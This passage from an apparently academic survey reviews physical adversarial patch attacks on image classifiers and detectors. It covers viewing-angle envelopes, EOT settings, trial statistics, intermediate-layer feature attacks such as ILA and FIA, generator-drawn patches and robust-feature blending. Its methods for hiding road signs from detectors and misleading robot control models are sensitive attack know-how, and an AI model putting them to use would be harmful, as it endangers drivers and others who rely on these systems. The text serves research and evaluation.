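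The matched test used the same vision transformer classifier to optimise the patches and to test them, so it does not show how accurately AdvScene predicts attacks on detectors or transfer between models. Yuan and Zhang also did not vary the lighting, so the envelope covers the camera's position and settings but not a change from sun to shade.

### The envelope in 87 scenes

Yuan and Zhang next tested patches in 59 single-object scenes from the CO3D dataset and 28 driving scenes with road signs from the Waymo dataset. They varied nine camera settings in each scene. Three describe the camera's direction, three its position relative to the object, and three its zoom and the position of the image centre. Each setting took 91 values, with three slightly different versions of each value, giving 2,457 rendered views per scene.

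The tests varied one setting at a time, so the results don't show how settings interact. A patch might still work at a greater distance or at an oblique angle, but fail when both occur together.

On CO3D, targeted attacks on three classifiers succeeded most often near the anchor view and much less often as the camera moved away. Untargeted attacks and attacks that hide the object from a detector worked over a wider range of views, though their attack gain also fell at large angles and distances. Rolling the camera around its line of sight had little effect because the patch stayed about the same size and shape in the picture. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at unfavourable angles and distances. Round and square patches gave similar results.

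In the driving scenes, moving the camera left often had a different effect from moving it the same distance right. The signs stood beside the road and the anchor view showed them at an angle, so moving one way made the view more oblique and moving the other way made it less so. The two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, also reacted differently to the same changes. A patch that hides a sign from both detectors in the anchor view may therefore work over a different range of conditions for each.

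The matched photographs are weak evidence for these driving results, because road signs are usually well beyond 3 m, where AdvScene was least accurate. The narrow envelopes on CO3D are more credible, but they come from patches that the attacker optimised from a single picture. Optimising over more camera positions might widen them, as it did for Han and colleagues' projected patterns, so AdvScene's results do not establish a limit on what such attacks can do.

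Yuan and Zhang optimised a targeted patch for an object in one scene, such as a book, and then placed it on objects of the same kind in other scenes. There, the classifier gave the target label only slightly more often than it did with no patch. Brown and colleagues had optimised their patch over many photographs to avoid this dependence on one scene.

### Which attack settings widen the envelope

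Yuan and Zhang also used the CO3D scenes to compare ways of making a targeted patch. They first changed the range of transformations in EOT.

| EOT setting | Sampled views per step | Rotation | Scale | Colour and brightness | Result in the scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None | Almost no success beyond the anchor view |
| Weak | 4 | ±5° | 0.95–1.05 | 0.95–1.05 | Slightly better |
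| Strong | 8 | ±20° | 0.70–1.25 | 0.75–1.25 | A much wider envelope |
| Very strong | 16 | ±30° | 0.60–1.40 | 0.65–1.35 | No consistent gain over strong |

An attacker therefore needs a fairly wide range of transformations, but widening it further helps little. The number of sampled views increased with the range, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

Yuan and Zhang then tested the parts of EOT separately. Geometric changes alone, such as rotation, perspective and scale, did almost as well as the full method when the viewing angle varied. Blur, noise and compression alone achieved almost nothing, as did lower camera resolution. But the test varied mainly geometry, which favoured patches prepared for geometric changes, so the result doesn't contradict REAP, where correcting the light mattered more than correcting the perspective.

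Full EOT worked over a wider range of distances than geometric changes alone, which fits with the gains Cheng and colleagues got from realistic blur. Blur seems to help when added to geometric changes but to be a poor substitute for them.

The usual penalties made less difference. Changing the weight of the non-printability score from 0 to 0.5 hardly affected the envelope. Increasing the total variation penalty, which makes the pattern smoother, helped slightly near the best distances and angles. Limiting the overall strength of the pattern had little effect, so an attacker may be able to make a patch less garish without losing much of the envelope.

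This comparison tested the patches only in rendered scenes, which can show colours that a printer cannot make. The result suggests that the printability penalty weakens the attack only slightly, but not that the penalty is useless for printed patches.

### How many independent trials there are

Video quickly produces thousands of frames, but neighbouring frames show almost the same view. In the vase experiment, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero recorded 500 frames for each of 80 combinations of patch and condition. In 53 of those combinations, the number of detections was either 0 or 500. Recording more frames from the same position would have added almost no information.

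Suppose a camera passes a sign three times and records 100 frames on each pass. The attack succeeds in 90% of the frames on the first pass, 60% on the second and 30% on the third, which averages 60%. If all 300 frames were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{300}} \approx 0.055$$

or about ±5.5 percentage points. But something evidently changed between the passes, perhaps the sun or the car's position in the lane, and it affected all the frames of a pass together. If each pass counts as one observation, the standard deviation is 30 points. With three observations, the multiplier from the t distribution is 4.30, and the margin becomes

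$$4.30 \times \frac{30}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 75$$

The resulting range of 60 ± 75 runs from below 0% to above 100%, so three passes give very little information about the average over future passes. With the same spread, ten passes would reduce the margin to about ±21 points and 30 passes to about ±11. Filming at a higher frame rate would not reduce the margin.

Matching each pass with one that has no pattern can greatly reduce the margin of error. Suppose the error rates without the pattern, in the same three sets of conditions, are 45%, 20% and 0%. The attack then adds 45, 40 and 30 points to the error rate, an average of 38 points with a margin of about ±19. The margin is smaller because some of the variation between passes also affected the bare sign, and subtracting the two error rates removes it.

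AdvScene's 2,457 views per scene show each scene in detail, but a conclusion about objects in general depends on the 59 scenes. Likewise, a trial with one print can't show how much prints vary, however many pictures the tester takes of it.

### Checking a published claim

These questions cover the most common gaps in a claim that a physical attack is robust:

- Did one fixed print produce all the results, or did the attacker make a new pattern for each condition?
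- Which angles, distances and lights did the test cover together, and how many pixels wide was the pattern at the farthest point?
- How often did the same error occur in the same views with no pattern, and with a plain sheet of the same size?
- Does the paper give success rates and image counts for each bin, or only an average?
- If the results come from overlays or renderings, how well did they match real photographs in each bin?
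- How many separate passes, objects and prints were there?
- Did the attacker optimise the pattern on the same model that the test used as the victim?

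## Attacks whose objective is set at an intermediate layer

Researchers developed feature-map attacks on image files to improve transfer between models, hoping that networks with different designs share more in their middle layers than in their last ones. Some also argue that the resulting patterns should survive a change in viewpoint or lighting, but the transfer experiments do not test this.

### From a chosen layer back to the pixels

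*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) treats the surrogate as two networks in sequence, $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$. The layers up to the chosen one form $\phi$, which turns an image into feature maps, and the remaining layers form $g$, which turns the feature maps into scores. The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker runs the clean image $x$ through $\phi$ and stores the feature maps $\phi(x)$.
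2. They run the changed image $x'$ through the same layers to get $\phi(x')$.
3. They compute a loss from the feature maps.
4. They carry the gradient of this loss back through $\phi$ to the pixels.
5. They change the pixels slightly to reduce the loss, keep the change within its limit, and return to step 2.

In the basic version, the attacker never uses $g$. The loss can therefore keep falling while the model still gives the correct label, so the attacker has to check the label separately.

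### Matching, displacing and weighting features

The 2015 attack by Sabour and colleagues minimises the squared distance between an image's features and those of a guide image. According to *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (2018), Sabour and colleagues showed that this works even when the two images look very different, but they were studying how networks represent images, not whether attacks transfer between models. *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019), by Nathan Inkawhich and colleagues, uses a similar objective to fool black-box models. Choosing a guide image from the target class makes the attack targeted. However, the features of a single photograph also describe its background and the object's pose, so the attack partly copies details that have nothing to do with the class.

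An untargeted attacker can push the features away from their clean values without a guide by maximising $\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|$. Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (TAP), a 2018 attack, does this at all layers at once and adds a term that makes the perturbation smoother.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, apply this idea to a patch against robots whose control models turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They maximise the sum of the absolute changes in the features and add a term that makes the patched features less similar to the clean ones. They also offer a mathematical argument for transfer. Suppose that the victim's features are roughly a linear function of the surrogate's, so that $\phi_v(x) = \phi_s(x) A + e(x)$, and that the remainder $e$ changes by at most $\varepsilon$ when the patch appears. Then

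$$\|\Delta \phi_v\|_2 \geq \sigma_{min}(A) \, \|\Delta \phi_s\|_2 - \varepsilon$$

where $\Delta$ is the change that the patch causes and $\sigma_{min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ can stretch a change. If this factor is 0.5, $\varepsilon$ is 2 and the surrogate's features move by 10, the victim's must move by at least 3. If the factor is 0.1, the bound is −1 and guarantees nothing.

Lu and colleagues found that a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the victim's features. They conclude that the two models share a low-dimensional subspace, meaning that they agree closely in a limited number of directions. In the other directions, the stretch factor may be close to zero, which would make the bound useless. The measurement makes transfer plausible but doesn't guarantee it, and changing the victim's features doesn't necessarily cause an error.

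Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, start from an image $x_1$ that another attack has already altered. That attack has moved the features by $d_1 = \phi(x_1) - \phi(x)$. Their Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) looks for a new image $x_2$, within the same pixel limit, whose displacement $d_2 = \phi(x_2) - \phi(x)$ goes further in roughly the same direction:

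$$L = -\, d_2 \cdot d_1$$

A limit on pixel changes restricts how visible the change is, but two equally visible changes can move a network's intermediate features by very different amounts.

Suppose a layer has two features and the starting displacement is (3, 4), which has length 5. One candidate, (3.6, 4.8), has exactly the same direction and length 6, so its dot product with the starting displacement is 30. Another, (9, 2), points about 41° away but has length 9.2, so its dot product is 35. ILA scores the second higher because its dot product is larger. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* reports that ILA's result often deviates from the starting direction in this way.

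Huang and colleagues also tried a version that rewards length and direction separately:

$$L = -\alpha \, \frac{\|d_2\|}{\|d_1\|} - \frac{d_2 \cdot d_1}{\|d_2\| \, \|d_1\|}$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ the first candidate in the example wins, and with $\alpha = 1$ the second does. This version lowered the accuracy of three victims by only 1.1 to 1.2 points more than the simple version did, and each model needed its own value of $\alpha$. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) replaces the single guide with many. It uses the images that the starting attack produces along the way to estimate which feature displacements raise the classification loss.

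Distance gives every feature equal importance, although many have little influence on the class. In 2021, Zhibo Wang and colleagues introduced the Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA), which gives each feature a weight. To calculate the weights, the attacker makes $N$ copies of the clean image, each with different pixels blanked out at random by a mask $m_n$, and averages the gradient of the correct class's score $s_y$:

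$$w_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial s_y(x \odot m_n)}{\partial \phi_i}, \qquad L = \sum_i w_i \, \phi_i(x')$$

Lowering $L$ weakens the features that support the correct class and strengthens those that count against it. In this example, an attack changes three features:

| Feature | Clean value | Changed value | Weight | Weighted, clean | Weighted, changed | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
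| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.3 | −0.15 | −0.45 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Total | | | | 1.45 | −0.05 | 7.25 |

The weighted score falls from 1.45 to −0.05, mostly because of the first feature. The third feature accounts for 55% of the plain squared distance but does not matter to the class, so an attacker who maximised distance would waste much of the available change on it.

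The averaging is meant to remove accidental weights. Suppose the third feature's gradient is 0.6, −0.5 and −0.1 in three masked copies, while the first feature's is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. In the first copy alone, the third feature looks two thirds as important as the first feature, but its average over the three copies is zero. The weights still come from the surrogate's final layers, so a feature that is important only in the surrogate can keep a high weight. Later attacks mostly change how they calculate the weights. The Neuron Attribution-Based Attack (NAA, 2022), for example, adds up gradients along a path of images.

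### Which layer to attack

The usual advice is to attack a middle layer, where features describe parts of objects and different models are most alike. Early layers represent edges and textures, and a change there has to pass through many more layers before it affects the label. Late layers are specialised for the surrogate model's own way of separating classes.

Huang and colleagues tested this by attacking one layer after another. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and limited each pixel change to about 4 levels out of 255. With ResNet18 as the surrogate, ILA transferred better than its starting attack at every intermediate layer they tried, and best at the third of the network's four main stages. The next table gives the victims' accuracy for that layer, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. I-FGSM repeats the fast gradient method in small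 steps, and MI-FGSM adds momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next. Both ran for 20 steps, while ILA ran for 10 steps after 10 steps of the starting attack.

| Model | I-FGSM | ILA after I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | ILA after MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet18 | 44.4% | 27.5% | 33.8% | 30.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 45.8% | 27.7% | 35.1% | 30.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 58.6% | 35.8% | 45.1% | 37.7% |
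| ResNet18 (the surrogate) | 3.3% | 7.6% | 5.7% | 11.3% |

ILA lowered the victim models' accuracy by 17 to 23 points more than I-FGSM did, but its attack on the surrogate was slightly weaker. It lowered accuracy by only 3 to 7 points more than MI-FGSM did, because adding momentum to an ordinary output-level attack had already achieved much of the gain that came from changing the layer.

Attackers usually cannot test every layer on the victim, so Huang and colleagues chose one using only the surrogate. For each version of the attack, they measured how much it increased the starting displacement at every layer, then chose the latest layer that still showed a peak. This rule gave the best or nearly the best choice in their tests. With GoogLeNet as the surrogate, it selected the tenth of 13 candidate layers, although the fourth did up to 1.3 points better when the attack started from I-FGSM.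 A middle layer is a reasonable first guess, but the differences between layers can be small.

They explain the pattern by two benefits of later layers and one cost. In later layers, the direction found by I-FGSM gets closer to the direction that fools many models at once. Fewer nonlinear steps also remain before the output, so moving in a straight line through feature space is more likely to cross the boundary between classes. But in the last layers, the surrogate's boundary is flat or almost flat, while the boundary that many models share probably isn't, and the attack fits the surrogate too closely. To test this last point, they added three linear layers to the end of ResNet18. ILA lost less strength in the late layers when nonlinear functions followed the added layers than when they didn't, which supports the explanation, but only for one network.

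Other researchers have measured what an attack does at each depth. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) trained extra models to predict the class from a single layer's features, and defined the disruption at layer $l$ as

$$p(y^{*} \mid \phi_l(x')) - p(y^{*} \mid \phi_l(x))$$

which is the increase in the probability of the target class $y^{*}$ as seen from that layer. Attacks on early layers proved very good at causing untargeted errors, so the best depth depends partly on the error that the attacker wants.

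*Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020) compared attacks on 5,000 images each. An output-level attack strongly disrupted only the layers near the surrogate's output. An attack on a single intermediate layer disrupted the middle layers of both models, but it disrupted the surrogate considerably more than the victim, so it can also overfit to the surrogate. Adding an output loss to a feature attack increased disruption in the last three layers and made the attack more successful. This fits the view of Liu and colleagues that attacks on features alone lack guidance from the output, which is why they optimize their vehicle textures for both objectives.

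These experiments changed pixels across the whole image, but a patch changes only one region. In a convolutional network, each value in a feature map depends on a limited area of the image. After five layers of 3 by 3 kernels without downsampling, that area is 11 by 11 pixels, so a patch in one corner cannot affect the features of an object in the opposite corner. An attacker with a small patch may therefore need to target a later layer than an attacker who can change the whole image. Vision transformers do not have this restriction, because they usually exchange information between all parts of the image from the first layer. Even a random patch greatly changes the features underneath it, so a large feature distance is weak evidence that a patch attack succeeded.

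### Transfer under equal conditions

In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) re-tested more than 30 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that every victim model classified correctly. Each attack ran for 100 iterations with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The ten models included older convolutional networks, the newer ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2, four vision transformers and MLP-Mixer. Each model served in turn as the surrogate for attacks on the other nine.

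They ran the attacks once with I-FGSM and once with a much stronger optimiser. At every step, the stronger optimiser adds noise to the image, shifts and resizes it, and drops parts of the perturbation at random. The table gives the average accuracy of the victim models over all ten surrogates.

| Objective | With I-FGSM | With the stronger optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores | 91.58% | 42.42% |
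| TAP | 91.25% | 51.54% |
| FIA | 80.07% | 54.14% |
| The attack from *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* | 79.85% | 41.50% |
| NAA | 72.65% | 42.60% |

With the simple optimiser, NAA lowered accuracy by 19 points more than the output-level objective. With the stronger optimiser, this advantage disappeared, and FIA and TAP became clearly worse than the output-level objective. Only one of the four feature objectives was still ahead, by less than a point. Poor settings probably don't explain this, because Li and colleagues tuned each attack for each surrogate on 500 separate images. They reached the same conclusion with 15 more victim models.

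The averages combine very different results for different surrogates. With the stronger optimiser, FIA left the victims' accuracy 2.5 points higher than the output-level objective did when the surrogate was ResNet-50, but 18 points higher with ConvNeXt and 24 points higher with EfficientNetV2. TAP did worse than the output-level objective on average, but with ConvNeXt it lowered accuracy to 27.26%, compared with 33.64% for the output-level objective. NAA also did slightly better than the output-level objective with ConvNeXt, and about 5 points better with MLP-Mixer. A feature objective can therefore still help with a newer architecture, but success with ResNet-50 is a poor guide to which objective will.

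Part of FIA's early advantage may have come from its masked copies rather than from the layer it attacks. Li and colleagues did not test this on FIA, but they did test three output-level attacks that also average gradients over randomly changed images. A plain baseline did better than all three when it was given the same random changes and the same number of gradient calculations.

Recent feature objectives do better in a newer benchmark. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used ResNet-50 to perturb 1,000 images, with 10 iterations and a perturbation limit of 16/255. This table gives the attack success rates on four other models, the last two of them transformers.

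| Attack | Type | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Final scores | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| ILA | Feature maps | 68.7% | 33.4% | 12.8% | 32.1% |
| FIA | Feature maps | 71.2% | 40.2% | 12.6% | 33.1% |
| P2FA | Feature maps | 97.9% | 84.0% | 43.7% | 83.2% |
| BFA | Feature maps | 94.1% | 84.8% | 52.7% | 82.3% |
| L2T | Image transformations | 95.1% | 90.7% | 63.2% | 86.4% |
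| OPS | Transformations and random perturbations | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

ILA and FIA hardly beat MI-FGSM except on VGG-16, and they did slightly worse on ViT. BFA and P2FA did far better. BFA treats features with positive and negative weights differently to suppress features specific to the surrogate. P2FA changes the important features directly and then searches for pixels that produce them. Attacks based on randomised transformations were still the best in the benchmark, especially on ViT. Some of these attacks calculate many gradients in each iteration, so attacks run for the same number of iterations can require different amounts of computation.

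The limit of 16 steps makes all these figures better than they would be under a stricter limit. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues that with a generous limit, visible distortion can cause errors by itself, and recommends 4 steps for untargeted tests. At 4 steps, most targeted attacks had success rates near 0%. The paper also recommends using only images that all the models classify correctly before the attack. Wang and colleagues count every wrong label as a success, which may explain why I-FGSM, MI-FGSM, ILA and FIA all score between 39.7% and 41.1% on an adversarially trained network. Much of that score is probably the network's ordinary error rate.

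Wang and colleagues did not combine attacks of different types, so their results do not show whether a good feature objective adds anything to the best transformations. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested such combinations by pairing its own feature attack, SAFER, with three kinds of image transformation. SAFER beat the best earlier feature attack by 2.8 to 3.9 points. This margin is between two feature objectives, so it does not show how much either adds to the transformation alone.

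### From other models to other viewpoints

There are two arguments that feature-map attacks should also survive a change of view or light. First, convolutional networks contain pooling layers, which keep only the largest or the average value in each small area, so a slightly moved pattern can produce almost the same features. Second, if different models respond to the same mid-level features, those features probably describe something stable about the image rather than an accident of particular pixels. A pattern that controls them should depend less on the exact picture the camera takes.

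Pooling helps with small shifts, but not reliably. For example, pooling that keeps the larger value of each pair turns the row (5, 0, 0, 0) into (5, 0). After a shift of one position, (0, 5, 0, 0) still becomes (5, 0), but after another, (0, 0, 5, 0) becomes (0, 5) because the 5 has moved into the next pair. Several successive pooling layers tolerate larger shifts, but they do not make the features independent of rotation or size.

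Rotation affects even the simplest features. A kernel that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour responds to changes in brightness from left to right. If a smooth change in brightness turns by an angle $\theta$, the response falls to $\cos\theta$ times its original value, which is 94% at 20°, 50% at 60° and zero at 90°. Later layers can combine kernels for different directions, and training on varied photographs teaches a network to recognise objects from several sides, but Dong and colleagues showed that networks still make errors on unaltered objects seen from unusual viewpoints. Changes in distance also cause problems, because a shape then fills more or less of the image area that one feature responds to. No choice of layer can restore contrast lost to glare.

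The second part of the argument is mistaken because transferring between models is different from working under a wide range of physical conditions. One patch might fool five models from the front but none from 40° to the side, while another might fool only one model but do so from every side.

The two properties could still have a common cause. A pattern tuned to every detail of one model's gradient may be fragile in both respects. Random transformations of the image, which EOT uses to make an attack work under a wider range of conditions, also gave the best transfer in the tests above. For targeted attacks, Wang and colleagues include a method that improves transfer by rendering the altered image on a random 3D object, under a random view and light. But this is evidence for varying the image during optimisation, whichever layer is used to compute the loss.

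Tolerating image shifts does not always help an attack transfer to other models. TIM, a 2019 attack, is designed to work on many slightly shifted copies of an image, which it approximates by smoothing the gradient. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it succeeded as often as MI-FGSM on VGG-16 (57.9%) and less often on Swin (19.0% compared with 28.1%). The approximation may be part of the reason, since Li and colleagues found that actually shifting the image works better.

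None of the digital comparisons tested a change of camera position. The closest test is a small one in which Li and colleagues gave the same I-FGSM images to the victim models with and without their usual resizing and cropping. With this preprocessing, the victims' average accuracy rose from 86.16% to 87.79%, and other attacks also became weaker. A change of viewpoint could weaken an attack much more, and the test gives no reason to think that a feature objective would prevent this. These attacks also used faint perturbations across the whole image, which printing would mostly destroy, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well a conspicuous patch would work.

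Any of the feature losses above can replace the output-level loss in the EOT average, so a physical attack can combine EOT with a feature objective. Lu and colleagues do this in their attack on robots, optimising a feature loss while randomly varying the patch's position, skew and rotation. They report that the attack works across viewpoints and across models, but the random geometry alone could explain why it works across viewpoints.

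## Attacks that build a pattern from features

Generator-latent attacks and robust-feature insertion usually compute the loss on the model's final scores, but they build the pattern from picture-like material such as fur, stripes or coloured balls. Its shapes are fairly large, so it should print well. Few experiments have tested whether it also works from more angles and in more kinds of light.

### Drawing the patch with a generator

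Casper and colleagues used BigGAN, which generates images of ImageNet classes. It passes a short list of numbers through a series of layers, which produce larger and more detailed feature maps until the last layer outputs pixels. The intermediate values are the generator's latents. Changing latents in a middle layer changes a shape or texture in the image rather than a single pixel. Casper and colleagues searched in three ways for changes that made ResNet-50, a classifier, classify the image as a chosen target class.

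| Version | What the attacker changes | How the attacker can use the result |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | The latents of a small square picture | Paste it anywhere, covering 1/16 of the image |
| Region | One square block of latents inside a larger generated picture | Only as part of that picture |
| Generalized patch | The same as for a region | Cut out the changed area, whatever its shape, and paste it anywhere |

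To cut out a generalized patch, they compared the generated picture before and after the change, smoothed the difference and kept the tenth of the pixels that had changed most. In all three versions the search minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l} \Big[ L_{CE}\big(C(A(x, \delta, t, l)), \, y^{*}\big) + L_{reg}\big(A(x, \delta, t, l)\big) \Big]$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the latents, $A$ the finished image, $C$ the victim model and $L_{CE}$ a loss that is small when $C$ gives the target class $y^{*}$ a high probability. The average runs over photographs $x$, transformations $t$ and positions $l$, as in Brown's patch, so this is EOT with a generator in place of free pixels. For patches, the transformations included changes of colour, blur, noise, rotation and perspective. For the other two versions they included only blur and mirror images, which did nothing to prepare those patterns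 for oblique views.

The remaining term, $L_{reg}$, controls the pattern's appearance:

$$L_{reg} = \lambda_1 TV + \lambda_2 L_{logistic}[D(P)] + \lambda_3 H[C'(P)] - \lambda_4 L_{CE}[C'(P), \, y^{*}]$$

Here $TV$ is the total variation and $P$ is the pattern alone, enlarged to a full picture. The other three terms disguise the pattern as a real object of another class. $D$ is a discriminator, a network trained to tell generated pictures from real ones, and its term penalises patterns that look artificial. $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities from a second classifier, $C'$. It is low when $C'$ gives one class most of the probability (0.33 for probabilities of 90% and 10%, 0.69 for 50% and 50%), so this term favours patterns that look like one definite thing. The last term favours patterns that $C'$ does not label as the target class. One of the resulting patches looks like a crane but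 pushes the victim's output towards "pufferfish".

### Comparing the generator with free pixels

Casper and colleagues compared seven variants of the patch attack, leaving out the generator, one or more disguise terms, or both. All seven used the same transformations and total variation penalty, and started from an image from the generator. For each variant, they made patches for random target classes until they had 250 that ResNet-50 did not label as the target when given the patch alone. They then pasted each patch into 100 photographs and averaged the confidence in the target class.

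The variant with neither the generator nor the disguise terms, which amounts to Brown's method, was the least effective of the seven. The variant with only the generator added differs from it only in how the pattern is produced, so the generator evidently made the attack stronger. This comparison is cleaner than most in the field because a better set of transformations or a smoother pattern cannot explain the difference.

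The comparison provides less evidence about why the generator helped. A generator can hardly draw speckle, so its patterns have coherent shapes, whether or not people can recognise them. Bagley and colleagues also got stronger patches by building them from larger pieces, using superpixels that don't depict anything. Part of the generator's advantage may therefore come from coarse structure rather than recognisable features. The comparison was also entirely digital, with full access to the victim model.

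### Printed patches

For the physical test, Casper and colleagues made another 100 patches with the generator and all the disguise terms. They printed the ten that had done best on the computer and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. Without a patch, ResNet-50 had labelled photographs of all nine objects correctly. Over the 90 photographs with a patch, its mean confidence in the target class was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318. The mean had fallen by less than half from the digital test.

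Because the mean confidence is 0.312, at most 62% of the photographs can have a confidence above 0.5, and the true share could be much lower. The large standard deviation suggests that some combinations of patch and object worked well and others barely worked. The researchers note that the 90 photographs are not independent, because they share ten patches and nine objects.

The experiment shows that some of the patches still work after printing. Casper and colleagues printed no pixel patches for comparison, so the experiment cannot establish whether those would work less well. They also give no results by angle, distance or light, so the range of conditions in which the printed patches work remains unclear.

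There is even less evidence on transfer. The researchers optimised 64 attacks of each kind on seven networks and tested them on an ordinary ResNet-50. Many failed, although a sizable fraction reached a mean target confidence above 0.1. Two of the seven networks were versions of ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which uses adversarial images to make a network more robust. They had the same architecture as the network being attacked, which probably made transfer easier.

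### Replacing the pattern with an ordinary picture

A patch of coloured balls that makes a classifier label a bee as a fly may work because of the balls or because of a finer pattern that people overlook. Casper and colleagues tested this with copy/paste attacks, which replace the optimised pattern with a picture of a real object. They made patches that cause this error, looked for something in them that resembled a natural object, and chose a traffic light. Pasting a picture of a traffic light into one photograph changed ResNet-50's output from bee with 55% confidence to fly with 97% confidence. Blue objects similarly made the classifier label Indian elephants as African elephants.

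Nobody had optimised the traffic light against ResNet-50, so a hidden pattern is unlikely to explain that error. But these successes were selected. For all but one of the attacks, the researchers tried up to ten natural pictures, and for each attack they show the six photographs out of 50 in which the target confidence rose most. They describe the evaluation as a proof of concept. The pairs of classes are also very similar, so a small change may be enough to switch the model's prediction.

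Copy/paste attacks could be unusually robust in physical use. A real traffic light has no fine detail that a printer might lose, and it is a solid object, recognizable from several sides. This is still a guess, though a reasonable one, because Casper and colleagues pasted their pictures in with software.

### The robust-feature hypothesis

The word "robust" in this literature comes largely from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, for example a measure of how furry the picture looks, scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

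$$\mathbb{E}[\, y \cdot f(x) \,] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it still agrees after an adversary has made the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[ \inf_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y \cdot f(x + \delta) \Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

Suppose that furriness has an average agreement of 0.5 and that the adversary can lower it by at most 0.2. Furriness is then a robust feature, because its agreement stays at 0.3 or above. A faint texture has an agreement of 0.8, but the adversary can lower it by 1.1, to −0.3, so that the texture indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training does not penalize a model for using the texture, which is more useful than furriness on clean images.

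To show that non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image very slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. The images looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with their correct labels. It was right 63.3% of the time when the new classes were chosen at random, and 43.7% when each class was replaced with a fixed other one. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The 43.7% is the stronger evidence, because a network that relied on the visible content in that version would consistently learn the wrong answer.

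The hypothesis seems to suggest building the pattern for a physical attack from robust features and avoiding fragile ones. Wang and colleagues do this in *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples*, arguing that non-robust features vary between models and disappear when photographed. Ilyas and colleagues, however, had argued that attacks transfer because different networks tend to learn similar non-robust features. They trained five kinds of network on the relabelled images, and the kinds that learned most from them were also fooled most often by adversarial images made on ResNet-50. Robust features might still transfer better, but these 2019 experiments do not show it.

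The division between robust and non-robust features is also less clear than the recipe suggests. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but belong together with the patterns behind robust features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds on networks that learn from pictures without labels. On the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, a network trained as a diffusion model kept 86% of its normal usefulness for classification when it learned from robust features alone, and 14% when it learned from non-robust ones. With ordinary labelled training, the figures were 88% and 65%. These results favour robust features, but Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on them without labels had hardly any resistance to attack. They question whether anyone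 has extracted generally robust features from real images.

For physical attacks, the set $\Delta$ of permitted changes matters most. Ilyas and colleagues allowed small changes to pixel values. But turning a print by 45° moves the whole pattern, and a coloured lamp can make two of its inks look alike. A feature can be robust to small pixel changes and still fail under rotation or coloured light.

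### Blending another class into a photograph

Wang and colleagues' method is the Robust Feature Coverage Attack (RFCoA). In a preliminary check, they found that ResNet-50 relied on feather texture in a clean picture of a black swan, but mostly on the neck, head and beak when the picture had added noise or was printed and photographed from several distances and angles. This makes the idea plausible, though a single example is limited evidence that it holds generally.

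In the first stage, RFCoA extracts features of the target class with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder $E$ compresses an image into a code and a decoder $D$ turns the code back into an image. The attacker encodes a picture of the target class and then improves the code:

$$f_t = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{CE}\big(M_i(D(f) + \delta), \, y_t\big), \qquad \|\delta\|_{\infty} \leq \epsilon$$

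where $M_1$ to $M_N$ are the surrogate models, $y_t$ is the target class and $\delta$ is noise. The result is a code whose picture several models assign to the target class in spite of the noise.

Ilyas and colleagues isolated robust features differently, using an adversarially trained network that had learned to ignore fragile ones. RFCoA optimises against a set of classifiers, and its formula allows the search to add fragile patterns as long as they survive mild noise. The formula also does not include changes in angle, distance or light.

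In the second stage, the attacker blends the code into a clean photograph $x_c$ with the code $f_c = E(x_c)$. A map $S$ marks the parts of $f_c$ that matter most for the correct class. RFCoA computes it by applying the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, to the size of the loss gradient at each position. It then weakens those parts and adds the target's features with adjustable weights $\alpha$:

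$$f_c' = (1 - S) \circ f_c, \qquad x' = m \circ D(\alpha \circ f_t + f_c') + (1 - m) \circ x_c$$

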